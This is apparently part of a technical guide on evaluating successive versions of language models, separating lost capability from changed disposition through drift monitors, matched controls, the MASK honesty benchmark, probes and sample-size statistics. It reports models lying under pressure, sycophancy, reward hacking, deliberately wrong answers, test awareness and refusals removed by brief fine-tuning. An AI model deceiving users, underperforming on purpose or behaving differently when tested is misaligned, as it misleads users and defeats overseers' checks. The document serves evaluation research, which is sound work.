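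At each checkpoint, they ran 115 neutral prompts and measured how far the average activity had moved along each direction. If **h**₀ is the average activity of the original model, **h**ₖ is that of checkpoint *k*, and **d** is the direction for a trait, scaled to length 1, then

drift along the trait = (**h**ₖ − **h**₀) · **d**

The result is seven numbers for each checkpoint. Nghiem and colleagues trained a statistical model on four datasets to predict the misalignment rate from these numbers, then tested it on three others. It missed 4 of the 217 checkpoints where more than 6% of answers were misaligned, and it raised 5 false alarms among the other 251.

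Nghiem and colleagues then used a dataset of dangerous advice about extreme sports to test whether the method was detecting misalignment or only that training had taken place. GPT-4o wrote a harmless answer to each prompt in the dataset. They fine-tuned four models on 1,000 dangerous answers and, separately, on the 1,000 matching harmless ones. They did this for three random samples, making 24 training runs in total.

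After the dangerous training, between 7.4% and 26.4% of answers were misaligned, depending on the model. After the harmless training, the range was 0% to 0.46%. These percentages are calculated after excluding refusals, program code and incoherent answers. The prompts, models and training procedure were the same, so the difference was probably caused by the content of the training answers.

Harmless and dangerous training were harder to tell apart by the models' internal activity than by their behaviour. In Llama and Qwen, the harmless training caused 72% and 65% as much internal drift as the dangerous training, so a large internal change in a new version is not evidence that it has become misaligned. The pattern across all seven traits was more informative than the total drift. The monitors missed 6.2% of the dangerous checkpoints in this experiment and raised false alarms on 0.9% of the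 others.

Such a monitor can help an evaluator decide when to run the alignment and capability tests, but it rarely gives advance warning. In 16 of the 24 dangerous runs on the three earlier test datasets, it raised the alarm at the same checkpoint where misaligned answers passed 6%. It also needs to be recalibrated for a different model. A version built on the smaller models missed every dangerous checkpoint of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, and it still missed about one in six after the researchers recalibrated it.

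Fine-tuning on harmless data can change a model's behaviour. Nadaf measured how much fine-tuning increased the log-probability of misaligned answers he had prepared in advance. A mixture of four harmful datasets increased it by 128.2, and a mixture of four harmless datasets, matched for size and variety, increased it by 115.2, or 90% as much. Without this control, he could have attributed the whole increase to harmful content. The match wasn't perfect, because he had to use unrelated technical questions for two of the control's four datasets. His measure is also much more sensitive than a count of misaligned answers, since a harmful answer can become more probable and still be very unlikely.

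A matched control alone can't separate lost knowledge from changed disposition. Harmful advice is often false, and training on false statements may damage a model's knowledge in a way that training on true ones doesn't. The small difference in capability between the two kinds of copies in EMERGE is consistent with this. Evaluators therefore need to run the capability set on both the control and the version they are investigating.

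Controls are also harder to arrange in monitoring than in research. A new release may combine dozens of changes, and a developer would have to train an extra copy to isolate the effect of any one of them. Training that copy is probably worthwhile only after the ordinary tests have found a problem.

### Subtracting the effect of lost capability

When both scores fall, an evaluator may want to know how much of the drop in alignment would remain if capability had stayed the same. One simple estimate is

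adjusted change = Δ*A* − *β*Δ*C*

where Δ*A* is the change in the alignment score, Δ*C* is the change in the capability score, and *β* is the number of alignment points lost for each capability point lost. In the running example, accuracy under pressure fell from 80% to 68%, so Δ*A* = −12. Suppose that the capability score fell from 90% to 84%, so that Δ*C* = −6, and that *β* = 0.8. Then

−12 − (0.8 × −6) = −12 + 4.8 = −7.2

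On these assumptions, lost capability accounts for 4.8 of the 12 points, and 7.2 remain. The figures are only an illustration, and the answer depends heavily on *β*:

| Assumed *β* | Points due to lost capability | Points remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 12 |
| 0.4 | 2.4 | 9.6 |
| 0.8 | 4.8 | 7.2 |
| 1.2 | 7.2 | 4.8 |
| 2.0 | 12 | 0 |

In this example, *β* can be derived by simple reasoning if the capability set contains the same questions without the pressure. The earlier version answered 90% of them correctly without pressure and 80% under pressure, so it kept eight out of nine correct answers. If the later version kept the same share of its 84%, it would score 74.7% under pressure. Lost knowledge would then explain 5.3 points of the drop, which makes *β* about 0.89. Starting instead from the later version, which kept 68 out of every 84 correct answers, gives a *β* of about 0.81. Either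 choice is acceptable, and the drop not explained by lost knowledge is about seven points in both cases.

*β* is much harder to find when the capability tasks differ from the alignment questions. One approach is to compare changes in alignment and capability across many fine-tuned models, but the relationship in EMERGE was weak. Domingues and colleagues report that the change in capability had a correlation of −0.27 with the shift in hallucination, −0.16 with deception, −0.07 with sycophancy and −0.04 with discrimination. The negative signs would fit lost ability raising the misalignment scores, but with correlations this low, a line fitted to the results could have a wide range of slopes. They conclude that lost capability explains only a small part of the shifts, though they don't rule it out. The correlations may be weak partly because the capability tests covered science questions, arithmetic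 and instruction following, which are a rough guide to whether a model has forgotten the facts in a hallucination test.

There is also no reason to expect *β* to be the same for every behaviour. A model that loses knowledge of chemistry may look safer on a test of whether it helps with chemical weapons, in which case *β* is negative. *β* also depends on which skill has declined, which an average capability score doesn't show.

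Harmful fine-tuning can lower capability and change disposition at the same time. If the most harmful datasets also do the most damage to capability, the two scores will fall together even if neither affects the other, and an estimate of *β* from those models will be too high. Models that have lost ability without learning any bad behaviour would give a better estimate. The matched controls in EMERGE can't be used for this, because on average they lost no capability. A developer could deliberately damage some copies of a model, for example by training them for too long on harmless but irrelevant text, but this might not affect the same skills as the update under investigation.

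An evaluator who can't estimate *β* can still calculate how large it would have to be for lost capability to explain the whole change in the alignment score. This value is Δ*A* / Δ*C*, which is 2 in the running example. For Ministral-3-14B, the hallucination rate rose by 50.5 points and capability fell by 6.67, so each lost capability point would have to add about 7.6 points to the hallucination rate. For Gemma-3-4B, the figure is about 2.6. These figures are rough because the hallucination averages leave out three of the thirteen datasets. Still, lost ability seems much less likely to explain all of Ministral's rise than all of Gemma's, even though Ministral lost more capability.

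The adjusted change may include the effects of a skill that the capability set missed, a different rate of refusals or a smaller share of coherent answers, as well as any change in disposition. Subtracting the change in capability score can also remove too much. The 22.6-point fall on GSM8K may mean that the models became worse at arithmetic, or that they learned to give wrong answers to problems they could still solve. In the second case, the fall is itself a change in disposition, and subtracting it would make the models look better aligned than they are.

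## Testing whether the model still has the answer

A capability score from other questions is only indirect evidence of whether a model knows the answer to a question it got wrong. To find out more directly, an evaluator can return to that question and try to get the right answer by other means. These are the main methods, roughly in order of cost:

| Method | If the right answer appears | If it doesn't |
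|---|---|---|
| Ask neutrally, then under pressure | The model has the answer, so an error under pressure isn't ignorance | The model may not know, or this wording may not bring the answer out |
| Reword the prompt or add worked examples | The model has the answer, provided the prompt didn't give it away | These prompts failed, but others might work |
| Ask many times | If it appears well above chance, the model has at least some of the knowledge | The model may hold a false belief or be withholding the answer every time |
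| Train briefly on other questions | The answer was probably still in the weights | The knowledge may be gone, or the training may not have suited the problem |
| Read internal activity | The network holds information about the answer, though it may be unable to use it | The information may be missing, or the reading method may be poor |

### Solving the running example

In the running example, the score under pressure fell from 80% to 68%. Suppose the evaluator now puts the same 1,000 questions to both versions without a user insisting on a wrong answer. The earlier version gets 900 right and the later one 800. (These neutral scores are invented, and they replace the 90% and 84% used above.)

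We assume for now that a version never gets a question right under pressure if it misses it when asked neutrally. The earlier version then abandoned 100 of its 900 correct answers under pressure, or 11.1%, and the later version abandoned 120 of 800, or 15%. So the later version has fewer correct answers and abandons a larger share of them.

How much each change contributed depends on which one the evaluator applies first. A version that had only 800 answers but still kept eight in nine would score 71.1% under pressure, so lost knowledge would account for 8.9 points and giving in for the other 3.1. A version that still had 900 answers but kept only 85% of them would score 76.5%. By that route, giving in accounts for 3.5 points and lost knowledge for 8.5. Neither order is more correct, so it is reasonable to average them, a method that game theorists call the Shapley value:

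| | Lost knowledge (points) | Giving in (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge changes first | 8.9 | 3.1 |
| Giving in changes first | 8.5 | 3.5 |
| Average | 8.7 | 3.3 |

A developer who blamed the whole drop on sycophancy would be working on the smaller part of the problem.

### Questions that both versions know

This solution has a weakness because the 11.1% is based on 900 questions and the 15% on 800, and the questions that the later version can no longer answer may not be typical. A model might well abandon weakly learned facts more readily, and fine-tuning might erase those facts first.

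Suppose the later version forgot 100 shaky facts and learned nothing new. Under pressure, the earlier version had abandoned 60 of those 100 answers but only 40 of the other 800. On the 800 questions that both versions know, the share of abandoned answers has therefore risen from 5% to 15%, which adds 80 of the 120 additional errors under pressure. The other 40 are on questions that the earlier version answered correctly under pressure and the later one has forgotten. The four overall scores are unchanged, but giving in now explains 8 points of the drop under pressure and lost knowledge only 4.

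The four scores alone allow an even wider range. Lost knowledge would explain none of the drop if the earlier version had abandoned all 100 answers that later disappeared, and 10 points if it had abandoned none of them. The evaluator should therefore repeat the comparison on the questions that both versions answer correctly when asked neutrally. This needs no new tests if the software saved the result for each question.

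Some of those correct answers will have been lucky guesses, so it helps to ask each question neutrally several times and keep only the questions that both versions nearly always get right. The initial assumption fails for any question that a version missed when asked neutrally but got right under pressure, and the individual results show which questions these are.

### The MASK benchmark

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, used the same kind of comparison to measure lying. MASK is meant to measure honesty separately from knowledge. Ren had also led the *Safetywashing* study. The benchmark has 1,500 examples, of which 500 are unpublished to check for overfitting. Each example concerns a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%.

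The test first gives the model a pressure prompt, which puts it in a situation where it has a motive to misstate the fact. It then asks about the fact neutrally three times and, if the proposition is a yes-or-no matter, adds two indirect questions. If the neutral answers are inconsistent, the model counts as having no belief. A judge model works out what each reply claims about the proposition, and a program compares the claims. The model has lied if its statement under pressure contradicts its belief, and it is accurate if its belief matches the truth. (In one of the six types of example, the prompt itself supplies the facts, so there is no need to ask for a belief.)

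These are the results for five of the 30 or so models tested. The last column is calculated from the two before it:

| Model | Accurate | Honest under pressure | Lied | Lies as a share of honest answers and lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 82.2% | 47.6% | 26.6% | 36% |
| GPT-4o | 78.6% | 21.8% | 44.5% | 67% |
| Grok 2 | 72.5% | 14.2% | 63.0% | 82% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 72.1% | 21.6% | 28.0% | 56% |
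| Llama 3.2 1B | 23.0% | 13.9% | 13.1% | 49% |

Across 27 models, the computing power used in training had a correlation of 87.3% with accuracy and −59.9% with honesty. Ren and colleagues conclude that larger models know more but are not more honest.

Ren and colleagues' honesty score is the share of examples on which the model did not lie, so evasions and missing beliefs also raise it. Llama 3.2 1B scored highest (86.9%), mainly because it often evaded the question or had no consistent belief to contradict. When only honest answers and lies are counted, it lied more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When they left out the examples on which a model had no belief, the negative correlation between honesty score and computing power became weaker. In monitoring, a version that has forgotten things could score better without being any more honest. The remedy is again to compare versions on propositions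 about which both hold a belief.

Models have improved since then. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of results published by Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was honest on 89.1% of MASK and Claude Mythos Preview on 95.4%. Developers have also used the benchmark in release decisions. The post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* notes that xAI set a limit of 50% dishonest answers, then released a coding model that was dishonest on 71.9%. xAI argued that few people would use the model as a general assistant.

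### Objections to MASK's labels and role-play

In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) question whether MASK labels individual answers correctly. In one example, a church's AI assistant knows about a rodent infestation, and a visitor asks whether the staff are aware of any rodents. The model admits that they are, but makes up the claims that the rodents stay well away from the sanctuary and that a professional firm is dealing with them. MASK labels this reply honest because the proposition it checks is only whether the staff know. A second judge that read the whole conversation often found lies in replies that MASK had labelled honest.

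Ren and colleagues checked 150 examples by hand, and their results matched the automated ones in 86.4% of cases. That is reassuring about the judge's reading of each proposition, but it doesn't show that a single proposition captures everything false in a reply. Smith and colleagues accept that this problem matters less when MASK is used to compare models, since differences between them will probably still be visible. The same should apply to two versions of one model, as long as they mislead people in the same way. But if fine-tuning replaced flat denials with admissions and invented details, the MASK score would improve.

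Another objection is that the model may treat the prompt as fiction. In one prompt, the model is a White House secret service agent hiding a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro's reply described the agent's posture and steady voice, as in a story. Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether they would be likely to meet such prompts in real use. The larger and newer models judged most of them unlikely and real developers' prompts much more plausible. When asked who had probably written the MASK prompts, Gemini often named an AI safety researcher. The questions themselves may have raised the suspicion. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) uses MASK prompts because they are likely to make a model remark that it is being tested.

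Gupta and colleagues complain that benchmarks of this kind blur the line between deception and following instructions. A version could therefore lie more on MASK because it has become better at playing its assigned part. A test in which an ordinary user insists on a wrong answer, as in the running example, mostly avoids this problem because nobody has asked the model to play a part.

Pressure can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its system prompt that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. They think its belief about its identity had changed. After MASK prompts, by contrast, telling Gemini that it could stop role-playing nearly always brought back its usual identity. An evaluator can similarly withdraw the pressure and ask the question again in the same conversation. If the right answer returns,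 the model still had it under pressure. If it doesn't, the pressure may have changed the model's belief, or the model may still be lying.

### Rewording the prompt and adding examples

Under the Codex definition, a model that gives the right answer to a reworded prompt is capable of giving it. Ren and colleagues added an instruction to be honest and truthful before each pressure prompt, and the honesty scores of two Llama 2 models rose by 12.2 and 8.8 points. The instruction contained no facts, so it can't have taught the models anything about the questions. But the score counts evasions as well as honest answers, so some of the rise may have come from models that stopped lying without giving the right answer.

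Worked examples in the prompt are useful when a model has the answer but has trouble presenting it, which can happen after fine-tuning. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) reports that Qwen3-32B had trouble following the answer format of a deception benchmark after one round of fine-tuning. The researchers excluded answers in the wrong format, which can distort a score just as excluding incoherent ones can. Showing the model a few complete answers to other questions might recover some of the excluded answers.

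A strict answer format can also hide what a model knows. Smith and colleagues looked at a test in which the model must answer a multiple-choice biology question with a single letter, and the prompt states that the right answer would help the user make a weapon. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then added that it was deliberately trying to disrupt the user's plan. A program that read only the letter would have recorded an ordinary error. The extra text suggests that the model chose to answer wrongly, though hardly as a serious attempt to deceive, since it told the user what it was doing.

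Trying more wordings of a question makes a lucky success more likely. If a model guesses at random among four options, ten wordings will produce at least one right answer about 94% of the time (1 − 0.75¹⁰). An evaluator should therefore look for a wording that works across many questions and test it on new ones. Both versions of the model also need the same number of attempts, or the one given more will appear more capable.

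### Asking many times

A single answer doesn't show whether the model is sure of it or would say something else next time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, generally collected at least 30 answers to each question. For GPQA and MMLU, they also changed the worked examples in the prompt each time. They then split the error into a systematic part, called bias, and a random part, called variance:

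error = bias² + variance

The calculation is easy to follow for a multiple-choice question. Write each answer as a list with a 1 for the chosen option and a 0 for every other option. Bias² is then the squared distance between the average list and the correct one, and variance is the average squared distance of the individual lists from their average. (This is one of three versions of the calculation, which gave similar results.) If A is the right answer:

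| The model's answers | Bias² | Variance | Random share of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| A half the time, otherwise B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| A nine times out of ten, otherwise B | 0.02 | 0.18 | 90% |

In the last row, variance makes up 90% of the error even though every wrong answer is the same. So an evaluator comparing two versions should look at bias and variance separately, as well as at the ratio.

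Hägele and colleagues found that the random share of error rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. In the Qwen3 family, larger models' errors were less random on easy questions and, less clearly, more random on the hardest ones. The researchers also tested averaging several answers from o4-mini. Averaging ten answers, for example, cuts the variance to about a tenth and leaves the bias unchanged. Averaging can therefore help a version that finds the right answer often but not consistently, though it won't correct a mistake that a version makes every time.

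The paper interprets errors dominated by bias as systematic misalignment, in which a model consistently pursues the wrong objective. But a version that starts giving the same wrong answer every time hasn't necessarily changed its disposition. A model that believes Sydney is the capital of Australia will say so in all 30 answers without any wish to mislead, and fine-tuning on false statements could give a model many such beliefs. On GPQA and MMLU, bias measures the distance from the correct answer, so it can't distinguish a false belief from a wrong aim. The split between bias and variance is better suited to the paper's wider question of whether the failures of advanced AI will look like purposeful action or like accidents.

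Random errors don't rule out a change in disposition either. A version might give in to the user at random 15% of the time on every question. Its errors would be mostly random, but it would still be more pliable than a version that gave in 5% of the time.

Repeated answers are much more informative when the evaluator collects them both neutrally and under pressure:

| Neutral answers | Answers under pressure | Likely explanation |
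|---|---|---|
| Nearly all right | Nearly all repeat the user's error | The model has the answer and gives in |
| Nearly all right | Some right, some wrong | The model sometimes gives in, or the pressure disturbs its recall |
| The same wrong answer each time | That same answer, even if the user suggests another | The model holds a false belief |
| Scattered | Nearly all repeat the user's error | The model doesn't know and adopts the user's answer |

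In MASK's test with repeated pressure, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied on 26.6% of examples in a single run and on 42.1% at least once in ten runs. If it had been equally likely to lie on every example, it would have lied at least once on about 95% of them. Its lies were evidently concentrated on particular examples, so an evaluator could learn more by examining those examples than from the overall rate alone.

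### Brief training on other questions

If no prompt recovers an answer, a little training may recover it. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, tested this on a model they trained from scratch, so that they knew exactly which facts it had seen. They invented 200,000 people, each with a birthday, a university, an employer and three other attributes. They trained the model first on statements about 100,000 of these people, then to answer questions about the same people, and finally to answer questions about 20,000 new people.

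Accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to around 10% within the first 150 steps of the final stage. Zheng and colleagues doubted that so little training could have erased so many facts. They took copies of the model from different points in training, trained each one for a single pass on half of the old questions, and tested it on the other half. Copies from the first 150 steps recovered to nearly 100%. The copy from the end of the final stage reached 96%, though it had answered only about 11% of the old questions correctly before the extra training.

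This is strong evidence that the knowledge had survived. The facts were arbitrary, so learning one person's birthday couldn't help the model work out another's. A model that had forgotten the second half would have scored close to zero. The remaining four points may be real forgetting. Large commercial models might not recover as completely, since the experiment used a specially trained model and one narrow kind of question.

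Zheng and colleagues use "task alignment" for the ability the model had lost, which is to apply its stored knowledge to a particular kind of task. The term does not refer to alignment with human intentions. A model that has lost task alignment may fail to retrieve a birthday it has stored without being any less honest, so an evaluator who saw the answers return would be wrong to conclude that the model had been withholding them.

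In the running example, this could change how the evaluator interprets the 8.7 points attributed to lost knowledge. The evaluator could briefly train a copy of the later version on 500 of the questions, asked neutrally and with correct answers, and test it on the other 500. If its neutral accuracy rose from 80% to nearly 90%, most of the missing answers would still be in the weights, and the developer would not have to teach the facts again. If it stayed at 80%, the missing answers would probably be gone, or at least not recoverable with that training. The earlier version should get the same training, because practice might improve its score too.

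Real facts are often related, so training on half of a real question set can teach a model some answers in the other half. Training on an unrelated subject avoids this. Zheng and colleagues trained a Llama 3 model on eight tasks in turn and found that accuracy on an earlier task could drop to zero and then rebound as the model learned later ones. When answers return like this, the new training probably did not teach them. But if unrelated training doesn't bring the answers back, the evaluator still needs to try related questions, which are more likely to restore a lost format.

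Their experiment on safety training is harder to interpret. Training on ten examples designed to make Llama 2 obey any request cut its refusal rate on harmful requests from 100% to 0%, and training on ten refusals restored it to about 99%. Zheng and colleagues take this as another case of spurious forgetting. But refusing is a general habit, and ten examples might be enough to teach it again from scratch, though they could not have taught the model thousands of unrelated birthdays.

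### Reading and changing internal activity

An evaluator with access to the weights can also look for the answer inside the network. A probe might indicate that the model represents a statement as false while asserting it, which would suggest that the model has the correct answer. But training a probe requires examples correctly labelled as honest or deceptive, and Smith and colleagues argue that researchers don't yet have enough reliable examples of strategic deception.

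Probes can also react to the wrong thing. Gupta and colleagues found that two published deception probes often flagged text with no intent to deceive, such as sarcasm, an actor reciting a deceptive line, and a medieval peasant's mistaken beliefs. *Telling FIBS* (2026) includes examples that could expose this fault. In one, the model plays an attorney who denies rumours of a client's divorce, then answers truthfully when asked whether its denial mentioned a certain name. A probe that responds only to the deceptive setting will flag the truthful answer too.

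An accurate probe shows that the information is present, but the model might still be unable to use it when it answers. A more direct test is to change the network's activity and see whether the model then gives the right answer. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), adding patterns associated with honesty to the activity of Llama 3.3 70B raised its MASK honesty score from 53.6% to between 75.5% and 81.2%, depending on the method. The improvement was largest on facts that the model had already learned or been given in the prompt.

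In *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing* (2026), researchers edited selected weights in a Llama model, then instructed it to lie when answering 100 questions that they had not used to choose those weights. The edit raised correct answers from 32% to 92% and reduced clear false claims from 68.4% to 8.3%. An edit of similar size to randomly chosen weights left false claims at 66.5%, so disturbing the network was not enough by itself. The model must have had most of those answers before the edit, since the method involves no training that could have taught them. If such an edit failed to bring an answer back, the result would be much harder to interpret, because the edit might have missed the weights responsible or damaged others that the model needed.

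## How many samples to hold out

Every comparison between two versions of a model uses a limited number of questions, so part of any difference in score is due to chance. An evaluator has to decide how many capability tasks are enough to tell a real loss from a chance difference. A number of tasks is clearer than a percentage, which could refer to the share of available tasks that a developer withholds from training, the share of the testing budget that goes to capability, or the share of live requests that are really test tasks.

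### Three different shares

The number of tasks withheld from training matters far more than their share of the total stock, because the chance error in a score depends on how many questions the model answered. A test that needs 1,100 questions would use 11% of a stock of 10,000 but only about 0.1% of a stock of a million. A developer who always withheld 10% would have far too few questions from a stock of 1,000 and would needlessly give up training material from a stock of a million. The number withheld should include replacements, since a set becomes less useful as developers reuse it. A team that tests 20 versions a year with 460 questions each time, and retires each batch after three versions, needs seven batches, or 3,220 questions.

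The same is true of live use. Netflix uses an AI judge to check short texts that explain why it recommends a title. Kong, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations*, describe how human raters re-examine about 300 of these texts a week, out of hundreds of thousands. If 75% of a random sample of 300 were good, the true rate would probably be within five points of that, whether Netflix had produced 300,000 texts or three million. (Netflix deliberately samples more of its newer titles, so its own margin will differ.)

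Those 300 are real outputs. To test capability in live use, an evaluator would have to mix tasks with known answers into the ordinary requests. These tasks test the serving software as well as the model, but a small number of them will miss a fault that affects few requests. Anthropic's routing error of August 2025 at first affected about 0.8% of one model's requests. Suppose a fault of that size cut accuracy on the affected requests from 80% to 30%. Overall accuracy would drop by only 0.4 points, and detecting that reliably would take about 158,000 planted tasks before the fault and as many after it. Recording which server handled each task and comparing the servers would take much less work.

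For the testing budget a percentage does make sense, but the right one depends on how precise each test is.

### The smallest change a test can detect

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample of all the questions that someone could have asked. The score is then an estimate of the model's underlying skill, and its standard error measures how far it typically strays by chance. If *p* is the share of right answers and *n* is the number of questions,

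standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

If a model gets 80% of 1,000 questions right, the standard error of its score is about 1.3 percentage points. The true figure lies within 1.96 standard errors of the score about 95% of the time, which here means within 2.5 points.

To plan a comparison, the evaluator chooses two error rates. By convention, a test may report a change when there is none 5% of the time, and it should have 80% power, meaning that it detects a real change of the chosen size 80% of the time. A change then has to be about 2.8 times the standard error of the difference between the versions, the multiple that *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) uses for its own tests. This is the minimum detectable change. Turned around, it gives the number of questions needed to detect a change of *δ*:

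*n* = 7.85 × *V* / *δ*²

Here 7.85 is the square of 2.8 before rounding, and *V* is the variance of the difference between the versions on a single question.

Suppose the evaluator wants to detect a fall from 80% to 75%. If the two versions answer different questions, or the evaluator ignores the fact that they answered the same ones, the variances add up:

*V* = 0.80 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.3475

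The test then needs about 1,100 questions per version. If both versions answer the same questions and the evaluator compares them one by one, most questions will have the same result both times. Say that 10% turn from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right. Then

*V* = 0.10 + 0.05 − 0.05² = 0.1475

and about 460 questions are enough. Comparing question by question removes the luck of having picked an easy or a hard set, because it affects both versions alike.

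The saving depends on how many answers change. If 17.5% turned wrong and 12.5% turned right, the net fall would still be five points, but the test would need about 930 questions. An evaluator can estimate this from earlier pairs of versions. The table gives the minimum detectable fall from a score of 80%:

| Questions | Pairing ignored | Paired, 15% of answers change |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17.6 points | 10.4 points |
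| 200 | 12.2 points | 7.5 points |
| 500 | 7.5 points | 4.8 points |
| 1,000 | 5.2 points | 3.4 points |
| 5,000 | 2.3 points | 1.5 points |

Detecting a change half as large takes roughly four times as many questions.

The 12-point fall in the running example is more than six standard errors, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The evidence that the later version gives in more often is much weaker. It abandoned 15% of its 800 correct answers, compared with 11.1% of 900 for the earlier version, and the 95% interval for that difference is 0.7 to 7.1 points. A test would need about 1,400 questions to have 80% power to detect a difference of this size. Evaluators should therefore base the sample size on the quantity they want to interpret, which is usually noisier than the two scores it is calculated from.

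### Related questions and repeated answers

These formulas assume that each question is drawn independently. Many tests ask several questions about one passage, or translate one problem into several languages, and a model that misreads a passage may get all of its questions wrong. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which account for how closely results within each group agree. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error for an Anthropic model was about three times the ordinary one, so the questions were only as informative as about 1,000 unrelated ones.

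When an evaluator compares versions, what counts is whether the *changes* go together within a group. This is quite likely with forgetting, because a version that has lost a subject will miss many questions about it. If each group has *m* questions and the changes within a group have a correlation of *ρ*, the number of questions has to be multiplied by

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

With ten questions per topic and a correlation of 0.3, the test needs 3.7 times as many questions, or about 1,700 instead of 460. Adding new topics is better than adding more questions on the same ones.

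Chance also enters because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Miller separates this from the luck of choosing questions. If ω² is the variance between questions in the true difference between two versions, σ² is the average variance in one version's answers to the same question, and each version answers every question *K* times, then

*V* = ω² + 2σ² / *K*

Repeating questions reduces only the second term. In Miller's example, question difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to certain and the correlation between the two models is 0.5, so σ² is 1/6 and ω² is 1/12. (The paper gives ω² as 1/9, apparently because of an arithmetic error, so its results differ slightly from these.) With 198 questions, sampling ten answers per question instead of one reduces the minimum detectable change from 12.9 points to 6.8.

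The slip also affects a well-known rule of thumb. Miller calculates that detecting a three-point difference takes 969 questions, and suggests that new tests should have at least 1,000. With the corrected variance, detecting that difference takes about 730. Both calculations assume that the evaluator knows each model's exact chance of getting each question right. With a single right-or-wrong answer per question, it takes about 3,600 questions.

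For the same number of answers, new questions can detect smaller changes than repeats. In the example, the minimum detectable change would be 4.1 points with 1,980 questions answered once each, compared with 6.8 points with 198 questions answered ten times each. Repeats make sense when questions are expensive, as private held-out tasks often are. If writing and checking a question costs 50 times as much as getting one answer, collecting ten answers per question from each version is the cheapest way to reach a given precision in this example.

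Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is, can make the model always give its most probable answer. Miller advises against this because it changes the behaviour under test and can turn variation within questions into variation between them, which repeats can't reduce. It could also hide a loss of ability. If the chance of a right answer to a true-or-false question fell from 90% to 60%, the most probable answer would still be right, and the score wouldn't change.

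### A capability check that let ten-point falls pass

A large experiment published in August 2026 shows what small capability tests can miss. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for ways to train bad behaviour out of other models. (This is not the Chen who compared versions of GPT-4.) The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and worked on ten failures, including sycophancy, deception and hallucination, each in an open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent would read earlier research, propose a method, train the model for about half an hour, and get a score that the other agents could also see.

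The study used three kinds of benchmark:

- Three to five scored benchmarks for each failure produced the number that the agents tried to raise. The agents knew which benchmarks these were but never saw the test questions.
- One held-out benchmark tested the same kind of failure in a different setting, and the agents were not told that it existed. For deception, the scored benchmarks came from MASK and the held-out one was DeceptionBench.
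- The capability benchmarks were 300 questions from MMLU, 200 from GSM8K and 200 from IFEval, the same ones for every method.

The score measured how much of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect result the method had closed. It combined the benchmarks so that a method that failed to improve on even one benchmark scored zero. Chen and colleagues also excluded safety benchmarks on which the untrained model scored 5% or less, because the model might lack the ability those benchmarks required.

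For all ten failures, the agents' best method beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. The improvement largely carried over to bigger models and to conversations in which another AI tried to provoke the bad behaviour. Experienced human researchers, 28 in total, proposed methods for seven of the failures. The agents' best method did better on all seven, although the humans couldn't revise their proposals after seeing results. In a further trial, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours on an early checkpoint of Opus 4.8 and brought its alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model.

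The evidence about capability is weaker. Chen and colleagues rejected a method only if the trained model's 95% interval on some capability benchmark lay entirely below the original model's. They acknowledge that falls of less than roughly 11 to 13 points pass, and that the check "rules out a collapse rather than certifying that capability is unchanged". All ten reported methods passed, although IFEval scores fell for every one of them, and by between 9.5 and 12 points for five. The model trained with the method for reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored) also lost 10 points on GSM8K.

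Some arithmetic shows why the rule is so lenient. A score of 70% on 200 questions has an interval of about 6.4 points on either side, so two such intervals separate only when the scores are nearly 13 points apart. But chance errors in two scores partly cancel, so a gap of about nine points would be significant in an ordinary unpaired test. Both models also answered the same questions, and in a paired test a 9.5-point fall would have been significant unless nearly half of the answers had changed. The ten results together are stronger evidence than any one of them. They come from only five models, so they aren't fully independent, but ten falls out of ten would be unlikely if the training did no harm to instruction following.

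A lenient test is somewhat justified in a search like this, because the agents produced roughly 150 scored methods for each failure, and an ordinary 5% test on each of three benchmarks would wrongly reject about 7% of the harmless ones. But losing a few good methods seems acceptable when the aim is to find one. The tests also had to run in minutes because the study repeated them for every method. It could have kept the quick check during the search and then tested only the ten winning methods on several thousand questions, since the full MMLU test alone has 14,042.

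### Showing that capability has not fallen

A test that finds no significant fall does not rule one out. Suppose a version scores 78% on 200 questions on which its predecessor scored 80%, and 15% of the answers changed. The 95% interval for the change runs from a loss of 7.4 points to a gain of 3.4, so the fall is not significant, but the result is compatible with a loss of seven points. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) points out, in discussing claims that a shrunken model is nearly as good as the original, that a small enough test cannot detect any difference.

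In equivalence testing, the evaluator chooses a margin *m*, the largest change that would not matter, and needs evidence to reject the assumption that the true change is at least that big. The evaluator runs two tests, one to rule out a fall of *m* or more and one to rule out a rise of *m* or more. If both succeed at the 5% level, the versions are equivalent within the margin. This is the same as checking that the 90% interval for the change lies entirely between −*m* and +*m*. An evaluator worried only about losses can leave out the test for a rise.

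A change can be statistically significant and still fall within the margin. If the two-point fall had occurred on 2,000 questions, the 90% interval would run from −3.4 to −0.6 points, which excludes both zero and a five-point loss. In *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, four models did detectably better in one language than in the other, but the differences were at most 4.8 points, well inside a margin of ten.

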